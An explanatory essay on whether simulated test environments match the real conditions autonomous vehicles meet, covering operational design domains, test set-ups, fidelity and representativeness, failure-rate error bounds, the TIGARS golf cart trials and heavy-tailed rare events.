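# How well virtual test environments represent the world in which autonomous systems operate

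## Autonomous systems, simulated tests and operating environments

Driverless cars, drones, ships, robots and software agents act in surroundings that their makers do not control. Developers test them largely in simulation. A computer generates the surroundings, the system acts in them, and someone checks whether it acted safely. Developers then use the results to support claims about the system's safety in real streets, airspace or harbours. These claims hold only if the simulated surroundings match the real ones in the respects that matter. A system that may go almost anywhere can encounter far more kinds of surroundings than anyone could list or test.

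Much of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, and one road example can illustrate most of it. A driverless car is travelling along a city street at 40 km/h in light rain and approaches a junction without traffic lights. A van with the right of way is coming from the side. The car has to detect the van and slow down in time on the wet road to give way.

### What makes a system autonomous

A washing machine is automated but not autonomous, because its designers could foresee every step and write a rule for each. WMG, a University of Warwick engineering department that studies the safety of automated transport, observes in *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* that fixed rules also work well for a train with few track changes or a ship crossing the open ocean. They work much less well once there is traffic, weather and people on foot. WMG takes autonomy to involve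 some self-determination, meaning that the system can make decisions even in circumstances its rules don't cover. An *autonomous system* is therefore one that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, including in circumstances for which nobody wrote a specific rule. This is a matter of degree. The junction in the example has a clear priority rule, but no rulebook covers a van driver who hesitates, flashes the headlights and then sets off anyway.

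European law uses a narrower term for cars, "automated driving system". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis, within the operating conditions its makers designed it for. That task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

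The Commission also divides the task into operational and tactical functions. In 2022 it separated them by timescale, with milliseconds for operational functions and seconds for tactical ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced those definitions with descriptions of what each function does. Operational functions now cover small, continuous corrections of steering and speed, plus immediate reactions to avoid a crash, while tactical functions cover perceiving the surroundings and deciding on, timing and carrying out manoeuvres. For example, deciding to let the van go first is tactical, while controlling the brake pressure is operational. The division affects what a simulator must get right, because a test of whether the car gives way can often use a rough tyre model, but a test of where it comes to rest needs a more accurate one.

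The car's software usually works in stages. Perception software detects the van in camera, radar or laser data, localization software estimates the car's position, planning software chooses a path and speed, and control software turns the plan into steering and braking commands. Some newer designs replace part or all of this chain with a single learned model that converts sensor data into driving commands.

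### What a test consists of

Any test of such a system has four parts. The *system under test* is the autonomous system, or part of it, whose behaviour the tester wants to judge, such as a whole car or only the software that recognises vans. The environment is everything around the system under test. The *scenario* is a description of events in that environment, including the other actors and how they behave over time. The fourth part is a criterion that separates a pass from a fail.

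The Commission's 2026 regulation contains a junction test that shows the form such tests take, although it applies only to valet-parking systems, which drive a car to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The test starts with the car driving itself towards a junction, crossing or merging area while another vehicle is ready to claim the right of way. The other vehicle then arrives at about the same moment as the car, which should stop or yield. The Commission leaves the exact pass criteria to the approval authority, the public body that certifies the vehicle.

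"Yield safely" is too vague for a computer to score, so testers look for measurable quantities. A common one is time to collision, the time left before an impact if everybody kept to the same speed and path. For crossing traffic, the Commission calculates it by dividing the car's distance from the other vehicle's line of travel by the car's speed. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a car 30 metres short of the van's path has 30 / 11.1 = 2.7 seconds. A tester might fail the car if that figure fell below two seconds with the van still crossing, but can argue for a stricter threshold. WMG, University of Warwick suggests drawing definitions of safe behaviour from the codes that already govern human operators, such as the Highway Code on British roads and the collision regulations at sea.

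Scenarios differ in how demanding they are. The European Commission calls a scenario nominal if it is reasonably foreseeable and involves no critical interactions, as when the van arrives in drizzle with a clear view on both sides. Critical scenarios involve very improbable conditions or the limits of what the system can do. The Commission's examples include heavy rain and low sun glaring into the cameras. In a failure scenario, something in the car itself breaks, such as a camera that cuts out ten metres before the junction.

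Test scenarios also differ in how much they specify. A tester may begin with a sentence ("car yields to van at wet junction"), then set ranges (rain up to 2.5 millimetres an hour, van at 20 to 50 km/h), and finally choose exact values (1.8 millimetres, 35 km/h, the van appearing when the car is 30 metres away). A simulator can only run the version with exact values, so each set of ranges covers an enormous number of possible tests, and the tester will run some of them.

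### What a virtual test environment has to model

A *virtual test environment* consists of the surroundings, traffic, sensors and physics that a computer simulates, wholly or partly, to test a system. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. To compare the studies, it splits every experimental set-up into six components, each of which can be simulated or real: the road and its conditions, the other actors, sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the car's motion, and the computer running the driving software. Simulating the wet junction involves all six.

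A virtual test of an autonomous car at a junction must first represent the place and the weather, including the layout of the junction, any hedge that hides a side road, the rain, the standing water and the light. It must also represent both the shape and the behaviour of other road users. For example, a van driver may speed up or wave the car through, and a cyclist may come round the corner with her head down against the rain.

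The sensors need their own model because the car perceives the junction only through camera images and radar or laser returns. Simulated rain has to affect these sensors as well as appear in the scene, since real drops settle on the lens, headlights reflect off the wet road, and laser pulses bounce off water in the air. WMG, University of Warwick explicitly requires the virtual test environment to represent the effect of rain on the sensors if the developer says that a vehicle can operate in rain. Rain can also make the car's position estimate less accurate, for instance where a puddle hides the lane markings that the car uses to locate itself.

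The car's own motion matters just as much. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If the tyres allow a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs 8.8 metres to stop in the dry and 12.3 in the wet. A simulator that shows rain but keeps the dry-road grip would therefore underestimate the braking distance by three and a half metres. At a junction, a car that stops at the line in simulation could end up in the van's path on a real wet road.

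Computer timing is the least visible difference between a simulation and the real world. The real car's computer takes time to process each image, and may take longer when the scene is cluttered. At 40 km/h, the car travels 1.1 metres further for each extra tenth of a second of processing. If the simulator pauses the simulated world until the software finishes, the test doesn't include this delay.

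### Adding real parts to the loop

Testers can replace simulated components with real ones, and they name each set-up after what is "in the loop" with the simulation. In *model-in-the-loop* testing, everything is a computational model, including the driving logic, so an engineer can try out a rule for giving way before anyone has written the final program. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the actual driving software runs against the simulated junction. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds physical equipment, typically the car's own control computer, which receives simulated inputs, and this reveals processing delays. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a physical car drives in a partly or fully virtual environment. For example, it might brake on the wet asphalt of an empty test track for a van that exists only in its sensor data, which tests how real tyres grip a wet surface without endangering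 anyone if the car fails to stop.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the names of these test setups do not specify which components are real. One hardware-in-the-loop rig may have a physical camera, while another has only simulated images. Physical equipment does not guarantee a match with the full-size vehicle either. Researchers run closed-loop tests on small model cars with real sensors and motors, but success in those tests does not by itself show that a two-tonne car would succeed on a public road.

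Tests also differ in what happens after the system acts. In *replay*, the tester feeds the software a fixed recording, such as camera footage from a car that a human drove through the wet junction last winter. The rain, the van and the droplets on the lens are real, but the footage doesn't change in response to the software's actions. If the human braked early and the software would have braked a second later, the next image still shows the view from a car that is already slowing down. Replay can therefore show whether the software detected the van, but not whether the car would have stopped.

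In a *closed loop*, the system's actions change what happens next. If the software brakes late, the simulated car travels further, the van appears larger in the next image, and the software has to deal with that new situation. Small errors can build up in this way, or the system can correct them. In some of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, tests on fixed inputs and tests in a closed loop gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

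A simulator can also combine the two, letting the car move freely while the van repeats its recorded path. The loop is then closed for the car's motion but open for the van. If the car stops unexpectedly in the van's path, the van will drive into it, whereas a human driver might have swerved or braked. Anyone interpreting a test result therefore needs to know which parts of the simulated world could react.

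### Where the system should work and where it will go

An automated car's *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the developer says the system is designed to operate safely. It may cover types of road, areas, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for describing such conditions, gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, under 2.5 millimetres an hour, so its ODD must state that limit. Conditions can also depend on each other. In another of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and up to 40 km/h when it rains.

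An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as city junctions in light rain. A scenario adds events at one of those junctions. For example, a van appears, slows, and then pulls out.

The *target operational domain* (TOD) is the set of real conditions that the system will meet where it is deployed. BSI (2023), the British standards body, notes that these may include conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the conditions the product is designed to handle.

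Suppose that the car's ODD includes dry motorways at up to 70 km/h, and city streets and junctions in no more than light rain. A taxi company deploys it in an old town centre with no motorway, where rain falls at 15 millimetres an hour a few times a year. A junction in light rain lies within both the ODD and the TOD, so tests of it bear directly on the service. The motorway lies only within the ODD. Even a million flawless simulated kilometres on it, though valid evidence about the car, would be almost no evidence of how the car will perform in this town. A junction in a downpour lies only within the TOD, but the car will still encounter it because heavy rain can start during a trip. To pass a test in those conditions, the car must recognise that it has left its ODD and bring itself to a safe stop, rather than drive normally.

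ISO treats the TOD as a requirement that the ODD of every vehicle operating there should meet in full, but also says the TOD will often be wider than the ODD. These statements are compatible if full coverage is the aim and the TOD is often wider in practice. ISO acknowledges that in all practical cases no written ODD will cover every occurrence in a TOD.

WMG, University of Warwick stresses that a car shown to be safe in one area may be unsafe in another, depending on how far its operational design domain (ODD) overlaps with each. It contrasts driving in central London with driving in Leeds or Phoenix, and docking a ship in Tokyo with docking one in Singapore or Plymouth.

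### Why developers simulate at all

Testing a car on the road is simpler than simulating it, but the informative events are rare and some of them are dangerous. A tester could wait months for a van to pull out at a blind junction in heavy rain, and the van driver would then be part of the test without knowing it. In simulation, the tester can stage this event on demand, run it a thousand times with the van a little earlier or the rain a little heavier, spread the runs over many computers, and repeat them after the next software update. Some simulators give different outcomes for the same inputs, but simulated tests are still far more repeatable than tests on public roads. Road driving alone would also take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, a death rate comparable to that of human drivers.

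Simulators have a long history in aviation, although WMG notes that they have mainly been used there to train pilots rather than to establish that an automated system is safe. Safety testing places greater demands on a simulator, because an instructor can tell a trainee that the real aircraft handles a little differently, but a test result can be corrected only if somebody has measured the difference. New UN rules for automated vehicles therefore require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

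## Why a test result depends on the test environment resembling the real one

When a simulated car gives way to a simulated van, the tester has learned something about a simulation. People crossing the street need to know something else, namely whether the real car would give way to real vans. An argument has to connect the two:

1. A test is evidence about real operation only by inference.
2. The inference assumes that the differences between the test and real operation do not change the outcome.
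3. Anyone who relies on the result must therefore show that those differences are harmless.

Each step is roughly right, but each needs some qualification.

### A test is evidence only by inference

Nuclear engineers have made this kind of inference for decades. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, a computer-based protection system shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Testers put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim that it would fail in no more than one in 1,000 real ones (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). If a system passes all N such tests, the upper limit on its failure probability at 99% confidence is about 4.6/N. For 5,000 tests, that is 0.0009, just under one in 1,000.

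The arithmetic depends on assumptions that the 5,000 runs can't confirm. Bishop and Povyakalo list the ones given in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems. The tests must occur in the same proportions as real emergencies, they must be independent of each other, and the testers must be able to detect every failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the first condition more strictly, requiring the probability of generating each test case to equal the probability of meeting it in real operation.

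Tests on real roads also require inference. They eliminate the simulator's errors, but testers must still use last month's drives in one city to predict how the system will perform next year in another. Even test conditions that match the real ones perfectly may later stop matching. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies older software-reliability theory to chatbots and similar services, and points out that a change in software, hardware or environment can invalidate a claim that the tests supported.

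### Which differences change the outcome

Taken literally, the assumption that no difference changes the outcome is almost always false, and it is stronger than a tester needs. A simulated hedge may have the wrong leaves without affecting the result. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a difference matters only if it changes the car's behaviour and that change alters the verdict. Better image quality may not change the behaviour, while a small timing error can reverse the verdict on a car that is close to a braking limit. The extra 1.1 metres from a tenth of a second's delay hardly matter if the car would otherwise stop five metres short of the van's path, but they change the result if it would otherwise stop half a metre short.

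Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) therefore use the term "sufficiently valid" in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* for results that are valid enough for a stated purpose. Even a difference that changes the outcome can be harmless if the tester has measured it and can correct for it. So the inference needs a weaker assumption than step 2, namely that the differences remaining after any such correction don't change the outcome by more than the claim allows.

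### Who has to show that the differences are harmless

A pass looks the same whether or not the simulator is accurate, which is the main reason to put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the result. One objection is that simulation and reality differ in too many ways for anyone to show that every difference is harmless.

One response to this problem is to use simulated results only as a guide, not as evidence. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, do this to find an interval that contains a robot's true average performance with, say, 95% confidence. Before each real trial, their algorithm uses predictions from many simulators to bet against every candidate value of that average. The trial's outcome settles the bets, and the algorithm rejects any value against which it has multiplied its initial stake by 20. Poor simulators leave the interval wide,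 but the chance that it misses the true average stays at or below 5%. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were about half as wide as those from existing methods, and about a third narrower when there were 30 or fewer real trials.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) apply a similar approach to control software that learns in simulation. They check each new version against data that an older, safe version collected in production. If the simulator is bad, the method needs more production data, but the safety guarantee is no weaker.

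These methods don't require developers to show that the simulator is accurate, but they do require real trials. After 30 real trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for a robot arm that picks up boxes, but it is far too high for a driverless taxi. The real trials must also resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. Chen and Weng assume that each trial is an independent draw from those conditions, so 30 trials on a sunny afternoon measure performance only on sunny afternoons. Tangri and Calliess's method requires a safe version of the system that is already in use, which the developer of a new kind of vehicle may not have.

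### Representativeness, coverage and fidelity

"Resemblance" can mean three things, and a set of tests can have any two without the other.

- *Representativeness* is the degree to which the tested situations, and their frequencies, correspond to those of real operation.
- *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations that testers have tested at least once, whatever their frequency.
- *Fidelity* is how accurately the simulator reproduces chosen properties of a given real situation.

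In a hypothetical rainy town, a real car approaches 80% of junctions in dry weather, 15% in light rain and 5% in heavy rain. If it fails to give way in 1 of every 1,000 dry approaches, 4 of every 1,000 in light rain and 50 of every 1,000 in heavy rain, its overall failure rate is 3.9 per 1,000.

A tester with a perfect simulator runs 10,000 approaches in each kind of weather. Fidelity and coverage are complete, but the tests are not representative, because a third of them take place in heavy rain, compared with only a twentieth of real approaches. As a result, the average failure rate in the tests is 18.3 per 1,000, nearly five times the real rate.

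Now suppose that the tester runs 10,000 approaches in the same perfect simulator, drawn at their real frequencies. The list of situations to test also includes a van rolling backwards out of the side road. This happens once in 100,000 approaches, so the sample has only about a 10% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, coverage is incomplete, even though the tests are accurate and match real frequencies almost exactly.

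Fidelity can fail even when the tester runs every listed situation at its real frequency. For example, the simulator might give wet roads the grip of dry ones, and more tests of the same kind would only repeat that error.

### How far a simulated failure rate can be wrong

A short piece of algebra separates the error that comes from the mix of tests from the error that comes from the simulator. It uses these symbols:

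- x is a kind of situation, such as an approach in heavy rain.
- p(x) is the share of real operation that x makes up, and q(x) is its share of the simulated tests. The values of p add up to 1, and so do those of q.
- f(x) is the probability that the real system fails in x, and g(x) is the probability that it fails in the simulated version of x.
- Σ means "add up over all situations", and vertical bars mean "ignore the minus sign".

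All four quantities lie between 0 and 1. The real failure rate is R = Σ p(x) f(x), and the simulated failure rate is S = Σ q(x) g(x). Subtracting one from the other, and both adding and subtracting Σ q(x) f(x), gives

R − S = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] f(x) + Σ q(x) [f(x) − g(x)].

The first sum is the error from testing situations in the wrong proportions. It is largest if the real system always fails in the situations that the tests under-represent and never fails in the others. In that case it equals the total shortfall in those situations, which statisticians call the *total variation distance* between p and q:

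TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Halving the sum corrects for double counting, because any share missing from one situation appears as a surplus in others. If the tests over-represent the situations where the system fails, the error has the opposite sign but the same maximum size.

The second sum is the error from the simulator. It can't exceed the average difference between f and g, ignoring signs and weighting each situation by its share of the tests. Together these limits give

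|R − S| ≤ TV(p, q) + Σ q(x) |f(x) − g(x)|.

Suppose that the tester in the rainy town runs 90% of the tests in dry weather, 9% in light rain and 1% in heavy rain. The simulator also underestimates failures in rain, producing 1, 2 and 20 failures per 1,000 in these three conditions, where the real car would have 1, 4 and 50. The simulated failure rate is 1.28 per 1,000, about a third of the real 3.9. Of the 2.62 difference, 2.14 comes from the mix of tests and 0.48 from the simulator. The total variation distance is 0.10, so the formula allows an error of about 100 per 1,000, which is correct but nearly 40 times larger than the actual error.

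The bound comes from machine learning. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proved a version of it for classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another, such as a spam filter moved to a new user's inbox. That version uses twice the total variation distance. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) derives the tighter form, which uses the total variation distance without doubling it.

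Ben-David and colleagues expected their counterpart of the difference between f and g to be small, since people broadly agree about what counts as spam. This cannot be assumed for a simulator, because the term is the reality gap, expressed as failures. They also warned that estimating the distance accurately from a limited sample requires some knowledge of the distributions. The distance also allows for the worst conceivable pattern of failures, including patterns the system could never produce. The formula is therefore better at showing where an error comes from than at supplying a number for a safety claim.

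### Why a small distance is not enough

In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues score sets of test scenarios by their total variation distance from real operation. They explain that a value of 0.05 means the probability of any collection of conditions differs by at most five percentage points between the tests and real operation. That would be a close match for most purposes.

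Failures of a good system are rare, however, and they may all occur in situations that hardly affect the total variation distance. Suppose that a car meets a certain situation once in 100,000 miles and fails in it half the time, and that the simulator doesn't contain the situation at all. If each mile is one draw and everything else matches, then p is 0.00001 for this situation, q is zero, and the distance is only 0.00001. The real car will fail in this situation about 5,000 times in a billion miles, but a billion simulated miles will show no such failure.

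The bound still holds, since the error of 0.000005 failures per mile is half of what it allows. But a tester who ignored the distance and saw no failures would calculate, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3 in a billion miles. The real rate is more than 1,600 times higher. Whether a distance is small depends on the failure rate the developer wants to claim. If the claim is fewer than one failure in a million miles, a distance of 0.00001 is ten times the maximum rate claimed.

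For rare situations, the ratio between real and tested frequency is more informative than the difference. Bishop and Povyakalo show that when a system has passed every test, the upper limit on its failure probability is multiplied by up to the largest such ratio. In one of their examples, testers run 3,000 tests across five classes of emergency, with only six in the rarest class because they expect it to make up 0.2% of cases. If the system passes them all, the upper limit is 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of cases in real operation, the limit rises to 0.04.

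In this example, only 300 extra tests of the rare class would bring the limit back down to about 0.002. But the testers have to know that the class exists, and no statistical comparison of frequencies can reveal a situation that is missing from both the tests and the list.

### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. If it is easier to handle than real driving, the system passes tests it would fail on the road, which creates *false confidence*. A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen in reality. These *false alarms* lead engineers to work on defects in the simulator instead of defects in the car.

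Missed failures and false alarms can cancel out in a failure rate. Suppose 1,000 junction tests are each run in simulation and on a track, and the simulated car and the real car each fail 20 tests, with no test failed by both. The failure rates are identical and the verdicts agree in 96% of cases, but the simulation missed all 20 real failures and produced 20 false ones. The error bound ignores the signs of the differences between f and g because otherwise these errors would cancel and the simulator would appear flawless.

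A false alarm leads to wasted work or a needless rejection, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. A tester can reduce false confidence by making the pass mark stricter, for instance by requiring a time to collision of at least three seconds instead of two. A stricter mark will usually fail more safe cars, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want testers to report how often each error occurs, which requires repeating the same tests with real cars.

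### The TIGARS golf cart

A British and Japanese project called TIGARS ran into both problems with a golf cart. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports the trials. The cart, a modified Yamaha meant as a taxi on private land, used a stereo camera, a laser scanner and the image-recognition network YOLO to detect people and vehicles and set its speed. The team tested the cart early in its development, and the software is now old, so the trials are weak evidence of how well current systems detect people and vehicles. They remain useful because the team tried the same cart in two artificial environments and described what went wrong in each.

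One environment, ViViD, was entirely virtual. It sent the cart's software simulated sensor data from a drive along an ordinary road, and the testers could add cars, pedestrians and sensor faults. In the other, the real cart stood in a test room with its wheels turning on rollers while the team placed printed panels of people and cars in front of it. The room was too short for realistic distances, so the team scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow or stop.

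The virtual environment's simulated laser scanner was so slow that the team used only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Even on a powerful computer, processing 57 seconds of driving took about a minute, and the lag built up. Timing also varied from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable. If a result changed after a software update, the update might not have been the cause.

In the test room, the cart often failed to recognise a car printed on a panel. The panel showed the back of the car surrounded by blank white space, and YOLO, the cart's object detector, repeatedly classified the whole panel as a "bed". It often gave "car" as an answer too, but with a lower confidence score. It also labelled a piece of equipment in the room a "fridge". Bloomfield and colleagues suspected that YOLO had learned from pictures with different surroundings, and suggested printing the car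 on a road background.

Three faults appeared in the test room but not in ViViD:

- The cart had a low rate of vehicle detection.
- After a single brake instruction, it had to come to a complete stop before it could accelerate again, even if the software had already raised the target speed.
- The laser scanner missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot, or misjudged their distance, although covering that spot was part of its job.

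Neither the test room nor the virtual road was entirely reliable. The bed seems to have been at least partly a false alarm, because real cars don't have a white border. The braking fault shows how virtual tests can give false confidence. It came from an undocumented feature of the actual cart that the virtual version didn't reproduce, so no number of virtual miles would have revealed it. The laser fault is harder to classify, because scaling down the distances in the room brought objects close to the cart, where its distance readings varied widely. Without matching trials on a real road, nobody can say exactly how many of the faults would have appeared there.

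Bloomfield and colleagues note that ViViD was meant to test the control algorithm, but that the three faults were in commercial equipment that didn't behave as the team had assumed. Many of the problems they found cast doubt on the test environment itself. They concluded that they might not be able to trust a test even when it gave the expected result.

### Tests meant only to find faults

A tester looking for faults has good reason to ignore how often situations occur in reality. If a van rolling backwards confuses a self-driving car, it makes sense to simulate that a thousand times, even if it rarely happens. Zhao compares such "debug testing" to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult. "Acceptance testing" is more like the driving exam, and is supposed to show how the system will perform in ordinary use.

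A search for faults doesn't need a test environment that is representative of real use, though it needs some fidelity to avoid false alarms and benefits from coverage. But its results can mislead when they are used to judge how safe the system is. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Repairing many faults may therefore do little to reduce the failure rate.

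Testers can sometimes use the same runs for both purposes. In *importance sampling*, they test dangerous situations more often than they occur, then multiply each result by p(x)/q(x), the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests. In the rainy town, equal numbers of tests in each kind of weather gave a failure rate of 18.3 per 1,000. Weighting the dry tests by 2.4, those in light rain by 0.45 and those in heavy rain by 0.15 gives the true rate of 3.9 per 1,000. But this only works if the tester knows the real frequencies and has tested every situation in which the system can fail. Weighting also doesn't correct errors in the simulator.

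How closely a simulation must resemble the real world depends on the claim being made. One faithful simulation of a failure is enough to show that a car can fail at a junction in heavy rain, but showing that it fails less than once in a million miles requires simulating the right situations, in known proportions, with outcomes close to the real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues reach much the same view, and ask researchers to state the decision a simulation is meant to support before judging whether it is good enough.

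That advice is sound, but following it requires knowing which properties the claim depends on. The TIGARS team could reasonably have left the cart's braking hardware out of a test of its control algorithm, but not out of a test meant to support a claim about how the cart would drive. They had no reason to think the hardware mattered until they put the real cart on rollers.

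## How large the operating environment is

A tester who doesn't know which details matter could try to test everything. To work out how much testing that would take, engineers use the idea of a *state*, a complete description of the system and its surroundings at one moment. The *state space* is the set of all states that could occur. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides each state into the outside world as the system perceives it and the system itself. For the car at the wet junction, the outside part includes the rain, the hedge and the van, and the inside part includes the car's hardware, its software and the current contents of its memory.

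### Counting the combinations

Scenarios at a junction might vary by five yes-or-no conditions: rain, darkness, a hedge hiding the side road, an approaching van and the presence of a cyclist. These can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways. At one simulated minute for each combination, a simulator running at normal speed can run all 32 in about half an hour.

Five questions leave out most of what can vary at a junction. If the tester lists twenty factors instead, with five possible values for each (five levels of rain, five speeds for the van and so on), there are 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. If each combination takes one simulated minute, a large computing cluster might run a million of them every minute. Running them all once would take 95 million minutes, or about 181 years.

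A cluster ten times as fast would cut the time to 18 years, but adding two more factors with five values each would multiply the work by 25. The tester can also remove impossible combinations, such as a snowstorm at 30°C. Even if 99% of the combinations were impossible, testing the rest at the original speed would take nearly two years, and the tester would have to start again after a software update.

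### What the count leaves out

Speed, distance and rainfall vary continuously. Five evenly spaced values for a van's speed between 20 and 50 km/h leave gaps of 7.5 km/h, and a car that yields when the van is travelling at 35 or 42.5 km/h might not yield at 38. Using ten values instead of five for all twenty factors multiplies the number of combinations by about a million, and running each combination once would then take 190 million years.

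Testers usually handle untested cases by assuming that a system that passes one test would also pass similar ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of this assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. One is that an autopilot that passes a difficult test would also pass easier ones. The other is that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested violated these assumptions. Commercial fleets may run more consistent software, but their developers would have to show that before skipping similar cases.

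A junction also changes from second to second. If a van driver can speed up, hold steady or slow down in each of ten seconds, the van alone can behave in 3^10 = 59,049 ways. Adding a cyclist with the same three choices brings the total to about 3.5 billion for each of the 95 trillion starting combinations.

The tester also cannot write out all these sequences in advance and play them back, because people react to what the system does. Sifakis compares the system and its environment to two players in a game, in which each must anticipate the other's moves.

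The car's internal state matters too. If its cameras detected the van before the hedge hid it, the software may slow the car even though the van is now out of view. Another car in the same spot, whose cameras missed the van by a moment, may carry on.

Finally, the world changes as cities rebuild junctions and manufacturers release vehicles that appear in no training data. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this is why UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep collecting evidence from the field.

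### Rare situations that are common together

All these numbers concern factors that somebody has already listed. More computing power would help with those, but much less with situations so rare that developers seldom encounter them, and not at all with factors that nobody thought to list.

Rare situations matter mainly because there may be many kinds of them. In a *heavy tail*, each kind almost never occurs, but there are so many kinds that together they occur often. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman (2018) illustrated the problem with two imaginary worlds. In both, a driverless car meets an unsafe surprise about once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

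| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds the developers see | All 100, about ten times each | About 1% of them |
| Surprises after all the fixes | None, with luck | One per 1.01 million miles |

In the world with 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs improve the car by 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly concludes that a heavy tail could make the simple routine of driving, failing and fixing unworkable.

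It is uncertain whether real driving conditions follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes driving conditions as long-tailed but only "potentially" heavy-tailed. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) says that people often discuss the long tail without defining it, and attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the many dimensions of driving environments.

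A rare situation isn't always a difficult one, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* also notes. Few cars will meet a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, but a car that stops for anything the size of a person can handle one. So a long list of rare situations doesn't prove that a car is unsafe. This objection doesn't apply to Koopman's example, which counts only surprises that the car handles unsafely, but the example doesn't show how many of those there are.

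His example may also understate the difficulty for developers, since it assumes that every repair works. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses. He doubts that developers can catch enough rare events in the foreseeable future for cars to handle everything alone. He notes that companies already rely on remote staff to help cars when they cannot interpret a situation. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

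### Factors missing from the list

Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction sites, so it contained few yellow coats. A tester with a list of twenty factors would probably have included rain but not the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and all 95 trillion tests could then have been run without a pedestrian in yellow.

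The missing factor can also be a relationship between things on the list. In another of Koopman's examples, a person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. A list that records only "person present" and "stop sign present" has identical entries for both cases.

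Simulation can't reveal such a gap by itself, because someone has to put the yellow coat into the simulator. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in a vehicle is broken, therefore separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. For the unknown ones, it recommends exploring the real world and testing fleets over long periods. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce this road testing and found none that could replace it completely.

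### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Developers can't list the situations they have never met, but they can estimate how often they will meet one. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It needs only two numbers. If N is the number of observations so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once, then

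chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

If a car has recorded 10,000 situations, and 300 of them were of kinds it saw only once, there is about a 3% chance that the next situation will be of a new kind. This is because each of those 300 would have been new to a car that had recorded only the other 9,999.

Koopman's two worlds both produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but this *Good-Turing estimate* differs between them. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind occurs several times, so N₁ is close to zero and the next surprise will very probably be of a familiar kind. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, and the next has a 99% chance of being of a new kind. A developer who keeps a careful log of surprises could therefore check for a heavy tail instead of assuming one.

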